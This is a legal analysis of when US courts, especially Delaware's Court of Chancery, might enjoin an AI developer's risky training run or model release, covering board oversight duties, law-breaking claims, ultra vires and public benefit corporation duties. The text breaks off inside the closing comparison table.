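# Injunctions to stop a risky AI training run or release before harm occurs

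## What a court would be asked to stop, and the rules it starts from

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. American judges have long used injunctions to hold up mergers and close polluting plants. Requests for injunctions against AI developers are newer. A federal judge denied Elon Musk's request for one against OpenAI in March 2025, and California sued the company on 16 November 2026. No American court appears to have stopped the training or release of an AI model because a company's board neglected the model's dangers.

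A request for such an injunction might arise after a developer's safety staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and conclude that they cannot rule one out. The chief executive wants to go ahead anyway, and the board either never hears of the result or hears of it and lets the work proceed. Someone outside the boardroom, perhaps an investor or a state attorney general, then finds out and asks a judge to stop the model's training or release.

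### Stopping a run and stopping a release

A training run is the process that produces a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips in data centres adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders usually learn of a run after it has finished, if at all, so a plaintiff who wants to stop one has to describe something that nobody outside the company has seen. It can also be unclear what counts as a single run. Engineers train a model on text, then train it further with rewards for good answers, then adjust it again, and whether that is one run or three depends largely on how the developer labels it.

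The plaintiff must also explain how a model that no customer can use would hurt anyone. Thieves might copy the weights, or staff might give the model tools and network access during tests, but each possibility adds a step to the argument. A pause would do the company limited harm, because engineers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the last one. Its chips would sit idle, though, and lost time matters a lot in this industry.

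A release is much easier to describe in a court order than a training run, because it is a public act with a date and a product name. But developers often announce a model on the day they ship it, which leaves no time for a hearing. An order that comes after the release can still do some good if customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back, so a plaintiff who objects to publication has to win before the release.

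### Three kinds of order, and the usual test

Since speed matters so much, the plaintiff would probably ask for more than one order. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies and keeps things as they are for a few days until the judge can hold a proper hearing. If a federal judge grants one without hearing the other side, it lapses after at most fourteen days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer one. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial, and the judge grants it on a partial record, before the plaintiff has proved the case. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment after the plaintiff has won, though a judge can later change or lift it.

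Federal judges weigh four factors before granting a preliminary injunction, as the Supreme Court stated them in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money awarded after trial could not repair. That harm must outweigh the harm the order would do to the defendant, and the order must be in the public interest. Delaware judges apply much the same test, usually without treating the public interest as a separate factor. A later section takes up the hard question of how the test applies when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen.

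Likelihood of winning depends on the claim, so the judge has to start there.

### The oversight duty

A stockholder's most natural claim is that the directors failed in their oversight duty, which is to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports central risks to them, and to act on its warnings. This would be a derivative suit, which the stockholder brings on behalf of the company against its own directors. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, the suit would usually go to the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties without a jury.

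Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid doctors for consulting and research. Some of those doctors also referred patients to it, and federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare patients. A grand jury indicted the company on 4 August 1994, and the first stockholder complaint is dated the next day. The company paid about $250 million in the affair. The judge only had to decide whether to approve a settlement of the stockholders' suit, but he also considered what directors must do about wrongdoing they don't know about.

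Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, distinguished a board's bad decisions from its failures to act on matters it never considered, either of which can cost the company money. The business judgment rule protects decisions by presuming that they were informed, disinterested and made in good faith. Allen wrote that even if a judge thinks a decision stupid or egregious, there is no ground for holding the directors liable if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. For unconsidered inaction, he thought that directors must try in good faith to make sure that an adequate reporting system exists, but that liability requires "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

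The opening example could fall on either side of this distinction. If the directors read the test results, argued about them and voted to release the model, they made a decision, and a stockholder who calls it reckless must overcome the business judgment rule. If the results stopped at the chief executive's desk because nobody had set up a way for them to reach the board, the stockholder has some basis for an oversight claim. Under this doctrine, then, a board that considered the danger and went ahead is legally safer than one that never looked. Many readers will find that perverse. Allen's defence was that investors would be worse off in the long run if "ill-equipped judges or juries" second-guessed boards' decisions.

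The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006), a law firm's note on the ruling, sets out the two ways to breach it:

- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Ignored system.** The directors had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so cut themselves off from the warnings it would have given them.

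Both need bad faith: the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. Carelessness is not enough, however gross.

The facts of *Stone* show how demanding this is. AmSouth, a bank, had agreed to pay $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Treasury's financial-crimes unit had concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board oversight. Before suing on a company's behalf, a stockholder must normally ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The AmSouth stockholders lost because they had not alleged specific facts that cast doubt on the directors' good faith. By analogy, though no court has ruled on the point, a scathing report from an outside evaluator of AI models would not by itself prove that a developer's directors acted in bad faith.

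### What "mission critical" adds

A case about Blue Bell Creameries, which made essentially only ice cream, gave stockholders some hope. In 2015, listeria in its plants killed three people and forced the company to recall everything it sold. Management knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no report of them, though directors heard that a sanitation audit "went well".

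Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, let the suit go forward. The stockholder's complaint, based on Blue Bell's own records, described a board with no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring management to report on it. The directors answered that the company complied with federal food rules and that managers briefed them on operations at every meeting. Strine rejected both points because routine regulatory compliance is management's job and does not show that the board was monitoring food safety, and operational matters come up at any company's board meetings. Food safety at Blue Bell was "essential and mission critical", so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor that risk in particular.

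The phrase narrowed the question, so after *Marchand* a plaintiff can pick out the one risk on which the company's survival depends and ask what the board did about it. The phrase did not create a third way of breaching the duty or change the bad-faith requirement.

A company that depends on a single family of AI models resembles Blue Bell more than it resembles a conglomerate, and its dangerous-capability tests resemble listeria swabs. This is an inference, since no Delaware judge has said it. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) gives it some support. Matera, a law professor, expects courts to treat AI as mission critical where a company's core operations depend on it, though he mostly has in mind companies that use AI to catch fraud or compliance failures, not companies that build it. He thinks AI changes the evidence but not the legal standard. He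 also describes another kind of warning, a sign that the monitoring itself has stopped working. "We cannot rule it out" in the opening example can be such a sign, because the model may have become too capable for the tests.

### What a board has to do to be safe

Boeing stockholders have sued over safety oversight twice, with opposite results. The company's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Court of Chancery let the stockholders' oversight claims proceed in 2021, and the case settled for $237.5 million (Tian 2026, *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*). In response to the crashes, the board set up a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and managers reported on safety at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in mid-air because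 workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Stockholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

The stockholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from three years of board papers. According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the judge, Morgan Zurn, thought a steady flow of such reports might only show that the reporting system worked. "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is," she wrote. To count as a red flag, a warning must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The directors must have seen it, and it must resemble the misconduct behind the disaster that followed and go beyond the ordinary risks of the business. Once a system is in place and the directors attend to it, how they respond to what they learn is a business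 decision.

Any AI developer with a safety committee and good records of its meetings will cite this ruling. A finding that the developer "cannot rule out" a risk is equivocal, and a board that received that finding, asked questions and accepted management's plan for extra safeguards has done roughly what Boeing's directors did.

Other recent rulings have favoured stockholders, and they suggest where that defence would fall short. Yim and colleagues contrast Boeing with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, whose directors knew of an illegal practice but took a year and a half to end it while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. In January 2026 the same court let claims proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over reports of sexual assault. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, a nominal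 response that does not address the problem may not count as good faith.

Illegality matters a great deal to an oversight claim. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* summarises the August ruling as giving directors wide latitude over business risk but none to disobey clear legal duties. Strine's own list of failed claims includes one against the directors of Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. If no statute forbids releasing a dangerous model, the developer's lawyers will call the danger a business risk and compare it to Citigroup's mortgages. The plaintiff will cite Blue Bell, some of whose customers died, but the comparison is imperfect because Blue Bell operated under detailed food-safety law. Showing illegality is probably the weakest part of an oversight claim about AI.

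### Why these suits come after the disaster

Caremark's stockholders sued after an indictment, AmSouth's after the fines, Blue Bell's after the deaths and Boeing's after the crashes. They sued afterward partly for lack of evidence, since stockholders seldom have cause to ask for board minutes before a disaster.

The doctrine also focuses on harm that has already happened. Allen's list of what the plaintiffs had to show ended with proof that the board's failure caused the losses they complained of, though he allowed that the defendants might have to disprove this. Zurn compared each warning with the accident that followed it, but a plaintiff who sues in time to prevent an accident has none to compare. A derivative suit also recovers losses the company has already suffered. Strine called the stockholders' losses less consequential than the three deaths, "but nonetheless important for this litigation".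 In one such suit, Meta's stockholders went to trial in July 2025 with an $8 billion claim, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to get that far, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

Damages are not the only possible remedy. The Caremark settlement consisted of promises about future conduct, including a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year, and contained no payment for the company's losses. Allen thought the benefits "very modest" and approved the settlement because the claims were so weak. The company had agreed to those terms, however, and the next section examines the different case of a judge imposing them on an unwilling board before any harm has occurred.

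### No ruling yet on AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim based on failures to oversee AI risk. Akerman lawyers made a similar point the next month in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. No such ruling seems to have come since. The summer's important oversight ruling, the Boeing decision, did not involve AI.

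Two stockholder suits come close. In 2024 a Delaware vice chancellor dismissed a derivative suit over an alleged scheme by a telecommunications company's parent to pool customer data for training AI, because the stockholder had not shown that a demand on the board would be futile (Law360, *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile*, 2024). In November 2026 a stockholder of Alphabet, Google's parent, sued in federal court in California, alleging that the board ignored red flags about AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a complaint about copyright and about people's images and voiceprints. The complaint presents only one side's allegations and does not raise catastrophic risk.

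### Who the defendants are

Directors' duties depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, whichever court hears the case. So a plaintiff has to start with the developer's legal form. Two of the developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh against stockholders' financial interests.

| Developer | Legal form | What a plaintiff can sue it as |
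|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware nonprofit, based in California | A charity bound to its stated purpose; mainly a matter for the attorneys general of the two states |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC under the Foundation's control | A Delaware company with oversight and public-benefit duties; its stockholders can sue |
| Anthropic PBC | Delaware PBC | The same |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | SpaceX is a Texas corporation | Part of a Texas company; SpaceX's stockholders would sue under Texas law |
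| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed Delaware corporation | An ordinary Delaware company, through Alphabet's stockholders |
| Meta | Listed Delaware corporation | An ordinary Delaware company |

These corporate forms change. OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and bought xAI in February 2026, so the Delaware decisions above would be at most persuasive authority in a suit over xAI's models. xAI had begun as a Nevada public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026, according to a headline carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog. Once the shares trade, anyone can become a stockholder by buying one.

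A state attorney general can sue any of these companies for public nuisance or unfair business practices if its conduct affects the state. Such a suit does not depend on the directors' duties.

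## What stockholders can ask the Court of Chancery to stop

A stockholder who wants a Delaware judge to stop a training run or a release could bring four claims. The first is that the directors breached their oversight duty, and the second is that they knowingly caused the company to break the law. The third is that the company is acting outside its legal powers. The fourth, available only if the developer is a PBC, is that the directors failed to balance profit against the interests of the people the model affects. Stockholders have won early rulings on oversight and law-breaking, but only after the damage had occurred. Claims about corporate powers and a PBC's duty to balance interests have much less case law behind them, so the analysis of those is mostly inference.

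### An oversight claim with no loss yet

Under *Stone*, a plaintiff must show that a reporting system was missing or ignored, and that the defendants acted in bad faith. A stockholder with a single share may sue on the company's behalf, subject to conditions described below. Officers can be defendants too. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2024) note in *2024 Caremark Developments* that since a ruling about McDonald's, officers have had their own oversight duty, which includes reporting red flags to their superiors or the board. A chief executive who reads an alarming test result and keeps it from the board would be the obvious defendant, and her knowledge would be easier to prove than the directors'.

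The best argument for acting before a loss comes from a case in which a stockholder of the shoe company Skechers complained that three executives had used its two aircraft for at least 52 personal trips in three years, while the directors waited for a usage policy that never arrived. The judge dismissed the claim because the problem was small and contained. But Weinstein and colleagues report that the judge also recognised that some risks are so large that inaction alone can support an inference of bad faith, because "there is only one right answer", which is to do something about them. A model that might help someone start an epidemic poses a far greater risk than executive travel. If a board learned of such a danger and did nothing, a plaintiff could argue that it had already acted in bad faith, whether or not harm followed.

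The defendants will argue that judges treat harm as part of the claim. Skadden's *Caremark Developments* covers a dispute over Segway's accounts in which the judge wrote that liability arises only when someone knowingly disregards the oversight duty and "trauma" follows. The judge in a suit against Walgreens' directors suggested that a valid claim needs a corporate "calamity". A plaintiff who has only a test report can't show that either has occurred.

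The plaintiff can reply that those judges were deciding whether to award damages, which nobody can calculate before there is a loss. Bad faith is a state of mind that directors can have before anything goes wrong. Before a merger closes, Chancery judges already hear requests to block it because directors breached their duties. No Delaware judge appears to have extended that practice to an oversight claim.

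The reply seems logically sound, but the bigger problem in practice is that a board can cure its neglect within a week of the lawsuit. Once the directors meet, hear from the safety staff, ask some questions and vote to go ahead, the business judgment rule protects their decision. The Walgreens case shows how little a board may need to do. The company's pharmacies were dispensing more insulin pens than doctors had prescribed and billing the government for them. The audit committee met six times between April and October 2017 and updated the full board the day after each meeting. The company didn't fix its software until April 2018, and it later settled with the government for $209.2 million. The judge still found the complaint that the board had done too little, too late "incompatible with bad faith". A suit against an AI developer might achieve no more than a proper board meeting, though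 that would be useful if the directors had never seen the test results.

Directors may also say that they trusted the experts, and Delaware law protects good-faith reliance on staff and advisers. But Matera thinks directors must keep checking whether their reliance is still justified. He adds that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a spike. By the same reasoning, if a new model raises far fewer concerns than the old one, the board should perhaps ask whether the tests still work.

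### Asking the board first

The demand rule that defeated AmSouth's stockholders exists because an oversight claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. Judges dismissed the Walgreens and Skechers suits on the same ground, before any witness had testified.

The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge asks whether each director received a material personal benefit from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability. If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the stockholder need not make a demand. On a board of nine, the plaintiff must show this for five directors.

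Suing before harm occurs makes it harder to show that the directors can't judge the claim fairly. In an oversight case, stockholders usually argue that the directors face personal liability. If nothing has gone wrong, the directors have no loss to repay, and an order to pause a training run would cost them nothing personally. A judge could easily conclude that they are able to consider the request on its merits. The plaintiff might do better to attack the directors' independence, for example by showing that most of them owe their careers or fortunes to a chief executive who has a private stake in the release. Outsiders can often learn about such ties without seeing any test results.

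The stockholder could also make the demand. Under *Spiegel v. Buntrock* (1990), doing so concedes that the board is fit to decide, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal unless the directors acted in bad faith or failed to investigate reasonably. The directors can take weeks to decide, and the run may have finished by then. But a demand letter does warn them of the danger in writing, so they can't later claim not to have known.

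Owning a share today may not be enough either. Under section 327 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the plaintiff in a derivative suit must have held stock when the directors did what the plaintiff is challenging. Someone who buys shares in a newly listed developer because of an alarming news report may be too late to challenge the decision it described, but not too late to challenge later ones.

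### What a damages clause leaves open

Delaware lets a company's charter protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, covers only personal liability "for monetary damages", so a judge may still issue an injunction against the same conduct. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law, so it doesn't protect directors against an oversight claim, which requires bad faith.

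The difference between damages and injunctions matters when the directors' fault falls short of bad faith. Suppose they approved a release after spending ten minutes on a summary of the tests. They didn't neglect the subject altogether, and ten minutes probably isn't bad faith. It may be gross negligence, the standard Delaware judges use to decide whether directors informed themselves properly. If the charter has the usual clause, a plaintiff can't win damages from the directors for gross negligence, but can, in principle, win an injunction on that ground alone.

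The demand requirement removes much of this advantage. In *Zuckerberg* the court held that a claim covered by the charter clause doesn't put directors at substantial risk of liability, so it doesn't excuse the demand. Stockholders who challenge a merger as careless usually avoid this problem because they are about to give up their shares and sue over their own injury. A careless training run is mismanagement, which injures the company first, so the plaintiff would need another ground for skipping the demand, such as the directors' ties to the chief executive. The plaintiff could then rely on gross negligence to seek the injunction. Nobody seems to have tried this against an AI developer.

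### Why judges treat broken laws differently

Skadden's lawyers sort recent oversight suits by whether the company took a business risk or broke the law. ProAssurance, an insurer, took on an unusually large health-care client and then found it had set aside too little money for claims. The judge dismissed the stockholders' suit as hindsight and wrote that "business risks are shades of gray". The judge added that even in an extreme hypothetical case, the plaintiff would have to show bad faith. A stockholder worried about AI would argue that a model capable of mass killing is such a case, but would still have to prove bad faith.

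Suits over law-breaking have done better. Facebook's stockholders alleged that, after the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to end illegal privacy practices, it kept making money by giving business partners access to users' data. Walmart's stockholders alleged that its directors knew its pharmacies were failing to comply with a settlement over opioids and chose not to spend the money to fix the problem. Both suits survived motions to dismiss. A suit against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, also survived, but only on appeal. The trial judge dismissed it because a court in West Virginia had found the company's controls lawful. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss can't simply adopt another court's findings of fact.

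Judges take this stricter line because Delaware's corporation statute lets people form corporations only for a "lawful business or purposes". According to *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026), a law review article, the corporate codes of every state have a similar limit, at least on the surface. A director who knowingly makes the company break the law is disloyal to it, even if the stockholders get richer. The plaintiff therefore has to prove that the company broke the law and that a director or officer knowingly caused it to do so. Any stockholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf, again after making a demand or showing that one would be futile.

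This claim suits a plaintiff who sues before a disaster better than an ordinary oversight claim does. Directors breach their duty when they knowingly break the law, whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The judge in the Facebook case warned that directors can't take legal risks on the theory that a violation is "not likely to come back to haunt us". Demand on the board may also be easier to excuse, because fines and legal bills can cost the company money even if the model never hurts anyone, and no charter clause protects directors who knowingly caused those costs.

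### Which laws an AI developer might break

No law appears to forbid outright the release of a dangerous model, but some newer laws can help a stockholder because they turn a company's safety promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. If a developer has promised in its framework not to release a model until its staff have ruled out serious help with biological weapons, directors who approve a release without that finding have arguably broken the law. Without such a statute, they would only have taken a risk. A developer can guard against this by promising less, and a vague framework would be hard to violate.

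Promises to a regulator can serve the same purpose, as the Facebook and Walmart suits show. OpenAI made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. A stockholder might argue that a breach of those commitments should be treated the same way, though an agreement with an attorney general isn't necessarily an order with the force of law.

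Proving that the directors knew would be harder. The stockholders in the successful cases could point to large-scale or long-running violations. AmerisourceBergen, for instance, allegedly reported "astoundingly low levels" of suspicious opioid orders while its directors made only a show of oversight. A developer that skips one step of its own framework, under a statute less than a year old, has no such record. A memo from the company's lawyers warning the board that the release would be illegal would prove much faster than a long record that the directors chose to break the law. But few boards would go ahead with that memo on file, and few plaintiffs would see it in time.

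### Massey Energy, where a strong claim did not win an injunction

Lawyers call these suits over law-breaking "Massey claims", after a coal company whose stockholders failed to get an injunction despite having a very strong case.

Massey Energy was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, believed he understood mine safety better than federal inspectors did. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything except "run coal", and days later he sent another denying that he had put profits ahead of safety. A fire at the company's Aracoma mine killed two miners in 2006, and in 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over it. That year the directors also settled a stockholders' suit about safety. Under the settlement, the board formed a committee to report to it every quarter on compliance with mine safety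 law. Citations for safety violations still rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when federal regulators issued 10,653 citations and orders.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators appointed by the state's governor blamed basic failures: the ventilation had not cleared the methane, workers had not spread enough crushed limestone to keep coal dust from igniting, and the water sprays that should have put out small fires did not work. In 2009 federal regulators had ordered miners withdrawn from the site 48 times, nearly 19 times the national rate, because of repeated serious violations.

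Stockholders sued the directors and officers within weeks. Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better reputation for safety, offered to buy the company, and in January 2011 the board agreed to a price 25% above the previous day's close. The sale threatened the lawsuits because a company that buys a Delaware corporation normally acquires the corporation's claims against its own directors, and the old stockholders lose the right to pursue them. The plaintiffs asked the Court of Chancery to block the merger because the board hadn't tried to move the claims into a trust for Massey's stockholders. The board had never worked out what the claims were worth.

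Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, ruled five days after the parties finished submitting their case and one day before the stockholders' scheduled vote on the merger. He was then a trial judge, and it was eight years before his Blue Bell opinion. He wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and had little doubt that the claims against the directors would survive a motion to dismiss. The directors pointed to their safety committee and other measures. He accepted that this evidence would need careful thought at a trial, but for the time being he thought the facts supported an inference that the directors had gone through the motions while a company with a criminal record went on arguing with its regulators.

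Strine refused the injunction anyway. To prove that the price was unfair, the plaintiffs had to show that the claims were worth a lot compared with the company. Their expert valued the claims at between $900 million and $1.4 billion, but Strine thought that this measured what the disaster had cost Massey, not what Massey could recover from its directors. The plaintiffs would have to prove that each director knew he or she was breaching a duty. The directors had $95 million of insurance, compared with a merger worth $8.5 billion, and insurers typically don't cover deliberate wrongdoing.

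He also found no irreparable harm. If the price turned out to be unfair, the stockholders could sue the directors for money, ask a court to appraise their shares or press Alpha to bring the claims itself. He agreed that all of these routes were difficult but considered their existence enough. He thought an injunction might do more harm than good, because it would let Alpha walk away from the deal and leave the company with managers the plaintiffs distrusted. The stockholders could also vote the deal down the next day if they disliked it.

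The plaintiffs had also suggested that he delay the merger and hold a quick trial of the oversight claims before the deal's January 2012 deadline. He declined, partly because he thought rushing a trial of such serious charges would be unfair to the defendants.

The merger closed in June 2011. The lawsuit was then on hold for five years, first because prosecutors were investigating and later because Alpha went bankrupt. By the time the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017), Blankenship had a criminal conviction. Chancellor Bouchard dismissed an oversight claim that he considered otherwise viable, because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey stock.

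A plaintiff in an AI case can distinguish *Massey* up to a point. Massey's stockholders wanted to protect the value of a lawsuit, and nobody asked Strine to close a mine. A later award of money could make up for losing the lawsuit's value. A plaintiff trying to stop a dangerous release would be trying to prevent deaths, but it isn't settled whether the deaths of outsiders count as harm in a stockholder's suit. Strine remarked that the mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey and its stockholders.

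Other parts of the opinion will be harder for stockholders to overcome. A judge assumes the plaintiff's specific allegations are true on a motion to dismiss, but asks what a trial would probably show on a motion for a preliminary injunction. Strine had a guilty plea, thousands of citations and a damning official report before him, and he still wouldn't predict that a trial would show Blankenship had knowingly encouraged law-breaking and caused the explosion. He saw some tension in the idea that a man bent on profit had knowingly risked destroying his own mine. An AI developer's executives will make the same argument about their company. The Facebook, Walmart and AmerisourceBergen rulings decided only whether a case could continue, so they don't show that a stockholder would win an injunction on similar facts.

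Strine also noted that at that stage he could only forbid the merger, not order anyone to do something new. A request to make a developer hire outside testers could fail for the same reason. The plaintiff would be wiser to ask for a ban on the release, which the judge could lift after the testing.

The 2008 settlement of a stockholder suit gave Massey's board a safety committee, with quarterly reports, for nearly two years before the explosion, but the board left Blankenship in charge. A stockholder who accepts a new committee at an AI developer instead of a pause could likewise fail to prevent harm.

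### Acts beyond the company's power

Lawyers call an act outside a corporation's legal powers *ultra vires*. The doctrine mattered a great deal when charters confined each company to a stated business, such as running a particular railway, but it rarely comes up now because most charters permit any lawful activity. In Delaware it survives in section 124 of the General Corporation Law. Lack of power alone no longer makes an act invalid, but a stockholder may still sue the company to enjoin the act. The state's attorney general may sue to stop unauthorised business or to dissolve the company.

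A claim under section 124 has several advantages for a stockholder who wants to stop an act before it happens. The plaintiff must show that the company lacks the power to do the act and is doing it or about to do it, but the directors' state of mind is irrelevant. Because the statute describes a proceeding "by a stockholder against the corporation", the stockholder can argue that the claim is personal and needs no demand on the board. The section also sets no minimum shareholding.

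Suing early is also an advantage here. *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2012 ruling, explains that section 124 does not limit suits for breach of fiduciary duty but protects closed deals from some claims that the company lacked the power to make them. A Widener Law blog post discusses a merger that stood, despite a claim that it violated the company's charter, because the stockholder had not asked for an injunction.

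It is much harder to explain why a software company would lack the power to train a model. Law professor Kent Greenfield offered a possible answer in "Ultra Vires Lives!" (2001). He reasoned that because states charter corporations only for lawful purposes, an unlawful act is beyond a corporation's powers, or ultra vires. If he is right, a stockholder could sue to stop the company from breaking any law, without proving that the directors knew about the violation or that the company would lose money. Open Casebook's corporate law materials also treat a policy of illegal activity as ultra vires.

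His critics' best argument is the wording of section 124, which concerns a lack of "capacity or power", whereas the word "lawful" comes from the provisions on a corporation's purposes. A company with the power to train and sell models doesn't obviously lose it because one release violates a reporting rule. The Widener post had also interpreted the section narrowly, as covering only the powers that the state confers.

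Greenfield's supporters can reply that the charter connects illegality with lack of power, because a company authorised to do "any lawful act or activity" has, by implication, no authority for unlawful ones. They can also point to New York's equivalent section, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Defense of ultra vires* page. It applies to acts that are "otherwise lawful", so illegality and lack of power are separate matters there. Delaware's section has no such words, which may leave room for illegal acts, but that omission is weak support for so large a change.

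A practical objection is that Greenfield's theory would let the owner of one share seek an injunction over a late filing or a poorly lit loading dock, even where lawmakers had deliberately left enforcement to a public agency. The usual answer is that judges have discretion over injunctions and can refuse them for minor violations. A judge might still doubt that the theory is necessary, because stockholders already have a claim against deliberate illegality. In *Massey*, Strine used the same language about lawful business to explain why directors who knowingly break the law are disloyal. Greenfield's version would mostly add a claim against accidental violations. No Delaware judge appears to have granted an injunction on his theory, so a careful plaintiff would plead it alongside other claims.

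Section 124 lets the judge set aside a contract the company is acting under, but only if every party to the contract is also a party to the lawsuit. The judge may then award the other parties compensation for their losses, but not for the profits they expected. A developer that rents computing power for a training run has such a contract, so the plaintiff may have to bring the cloud provider into the case.

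### The balance a public benefit corporation must strike

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are PBCs, so their directors have a duty that the directors of Alphabet and Meta don't. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires them to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The directors must therefore weigh the safety of people outside the company, whatever the effect on the share price.

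Directors breach the duty to weigh the interests when they weigh them badly, even if no one has been hurt yet, which helps a plaintiff who sues early. For example, a board that rushes out a dangerous model to beat a competitor by a month has arguably given no weight to the people it endangers, and a board that never saw the test results can't have taken them into account.

The same section makes the claim difficult to win. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To defeat an informed, disinterested decision, the plaintiff must therefore show that every sensible person would have refused, not just most. Some sensible person will usually be willing to argue for going ahead because rivals are about to release something similar or because the model will speed up medical research. Owning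 the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so the plaintiff can't rely only on the money that directors will make from their shares.

The plaintiff's best reply is that the test protects only informed decisions. Directors who approved a release on the chief executive's word, without asking for the model's test results, would have a weak defense. Even then, unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to strike the balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on clauses that shield directors from damages, so an injunction is the natural remedy. But directors who face no damages can probably consider a demand fairly, so a derivative suit would face the same obstacle as a claim for gross negligence.

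Members of the public can't bring the claim, because directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Small stockholders usually can't either. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The 2018 version of the section, *Derivative suits*, covered only derivative suits. The present section covers every kind of suit, including individual ones, so a stockholder can't avoid the threshold by suing individually.

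OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had been valued at $852 billion that March, which makes a 2% stake worth $17.04 billion. Only OpenAI's largest backers, such as Microsoft, own that much, and they have little reason to want a pause. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, a $2 million stake will be enough, which is less than one eight-thousandth as much. A pension fund could easily hold that, and so could some former employees.

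The threshold applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement, so a stockholder with one share can still bring an oversight claim against a PBC's directors. The company may argue that a suit about dangers to the public is really a balancing claim, and no court seems to have decided that point.

Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can act without going to court. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority of the board. An ordinary stockholder who objects to a release must persuade a judge that the directors breached a duty, while the trustees can replace the directors they elect because they think them careless. But the trustees can't halt a training run themselves,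 and new directors need time to act. Anthropic also says that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### The four claims compared

| Claim | Who may bring it | What the plaintiff must show | Main obstacle before harm | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the oversight duty | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf, after a demand or a showing that it would be futile | No reporting system, or warnings consciously ignored, and bad faith | The board can meet, discuss the danger and turn its neglect into a protected decision | Decided cases after losses; inference before them |
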